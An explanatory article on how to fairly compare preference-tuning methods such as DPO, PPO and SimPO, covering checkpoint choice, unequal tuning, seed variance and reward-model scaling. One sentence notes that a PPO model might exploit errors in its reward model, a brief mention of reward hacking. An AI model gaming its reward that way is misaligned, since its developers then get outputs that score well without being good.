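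The DPO paper's dialogue experiment illustrates how much can depend on a single checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues used a PPO model that others had published instead of training their own, and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned base model. The cause is more likely a problem with that checkpoint or the way they prompted it than a general failure of PPO at dialogue, since Anthropic had already used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train a successful assistant.

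Rafailov and colleagues did not claim on this basis that DPO beat PPO. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. A model trained to imitate the preferred replies writes 128 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. DPO did about as well or better, according to GPT-4.

Best-of-128 is a reasonable stand-in for PPO because it optimises the same reward without a reinforcement-learning run that could fail. But choosing among 128 answers can make any particular answer at most 128 times as likely as before, whereas PPO has no such fixed limit. A well-trained PPO model could therefore do better than best-of-128, or do worse by exploiting errors in the reward model. The experiment supports the claim that DPO can match a compute-heavy way of using a reward model, but it doesn't show whether DPO beats PPO at dialogue.

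### Unequal tuning

A method can also win because its inventors tried more settings. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and each method's win rate against a common opponent varies across settings in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The best of 20 settings would average about 7.5 points above the mean, and the best of two about 2.3 points above it. Trying 20 settings for the new method and two for the old one would therefore give the new method an expected lead of about five points.

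The new method is sometimes the one that gets less tuning. Rafailov and colleagues say they did not meaningfully tune DPO's constant β in the summary experiments, so DPO may perform better than their results show. Comparisons should also account for sampling temperature, because PPO's summaries got much worse at high temperatures.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested how much of the reported differences between DPO-like methods comes from the setup. Single-stage methods such as ORPO and ASFT train a model to imitate good answers and to prefer them over bad ones at the same time, while DPO normally starts from a model that has already learned to imitate. The single-stage methods did worse at first, but caught up with DPO when the researchers gave them a separate imitation stage and an adjustable constant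 like DPO's β. These changes raised ASFT's score by 8.27 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test with an automatic judge.

That gain is about as large as the eight points by which DPO's 58% exceeds an even split, although the two scales are not directly comparable. Someone who compared DPO with the original ASFT could have credited DPO's formula with an advantage that came largely from the extra stage and the tuning. Some differences remained, and the most important factor was whether a method compares the chosen and rejected answers with each other or scores each one separately.

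*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length, and SimPO, which needs no reference model. The three performed similarly at their best settings, but their performance changed differently as the settings moved away from those. So a comparison could end in a tie at the best settings but produce a winner at less carefully chosen ones. The second result is useful to a developer who can do only a few training runs, provided that the paper presents it as a difference in robustness.

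### How many training runs to compare

Even with identical settings, two runs of one method can produce different checkpoints, because the training seed changes the order of the data and other random choices. Let σ be the standard deviation of the shift that one run causes in the win rate. If researchers train each method $R$ times and divide $n$ independent judgements evenly among the pairs of checkpoints, the standard error of the win rate is roughly

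$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{R}+\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

The first term comes from the training runs and the second from the judgements. More raters reduce only the second. With an assumed σ of 3 points, the margin of error for a claim about the methods would be:

| Training runs per method | Independent judgements | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 10 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 8 points |
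| 5 | 272 | 7 points |

Under this assumption, spreading the DPO vote's 272 judgements over five runs of each method would be more informative than collecting any number of judgements on one run of each. The true σ could be much smaller, and nobody can estimate it from a single run. Training a large model five times is often too expensive, but researchers could repeat the training on a smaller model to get a rough estimate of σ.

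### Changing only the reward model

Holding everything but one component fixed avoids many of these problems. The HPSv3++ study kept the training settings the same and changed only the image reward model. In a vote with 12 raters on 100 prompts, images from the model trained with HPSv3++ won 77.5% of the time. Even if the vote carried only as much information as 100 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 86%, so chance in the voting probably doesn't explain the result.

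Comparing two models that share a starting model, training data and amount of training gives better evidence about the cause of a win than comparing against a checkpoint someone else trained, because differences in those factors cannot explain the result. The comparison is still between particular checkpoints, and the lead could shrink or grow if the researchers trained the models again with new seeds.

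Identical settings can also suit one reward model better than another. Many training methods maximise the reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty:

$$2r-\beta\,d = 2\left(r-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,d\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $d$ is the drift. Some algorithms avoid this problem by rescaling the rewards, but the best learning rate or length of training may still differ between reward models. A fairer test would tune the training settings for each reward model with the same number of trials, then train several times with the chosen settings and have raters compare the new checkpoints. The result would apply to reward models used with that training algorithm, and would not show whether the algorithm is better than DPO.
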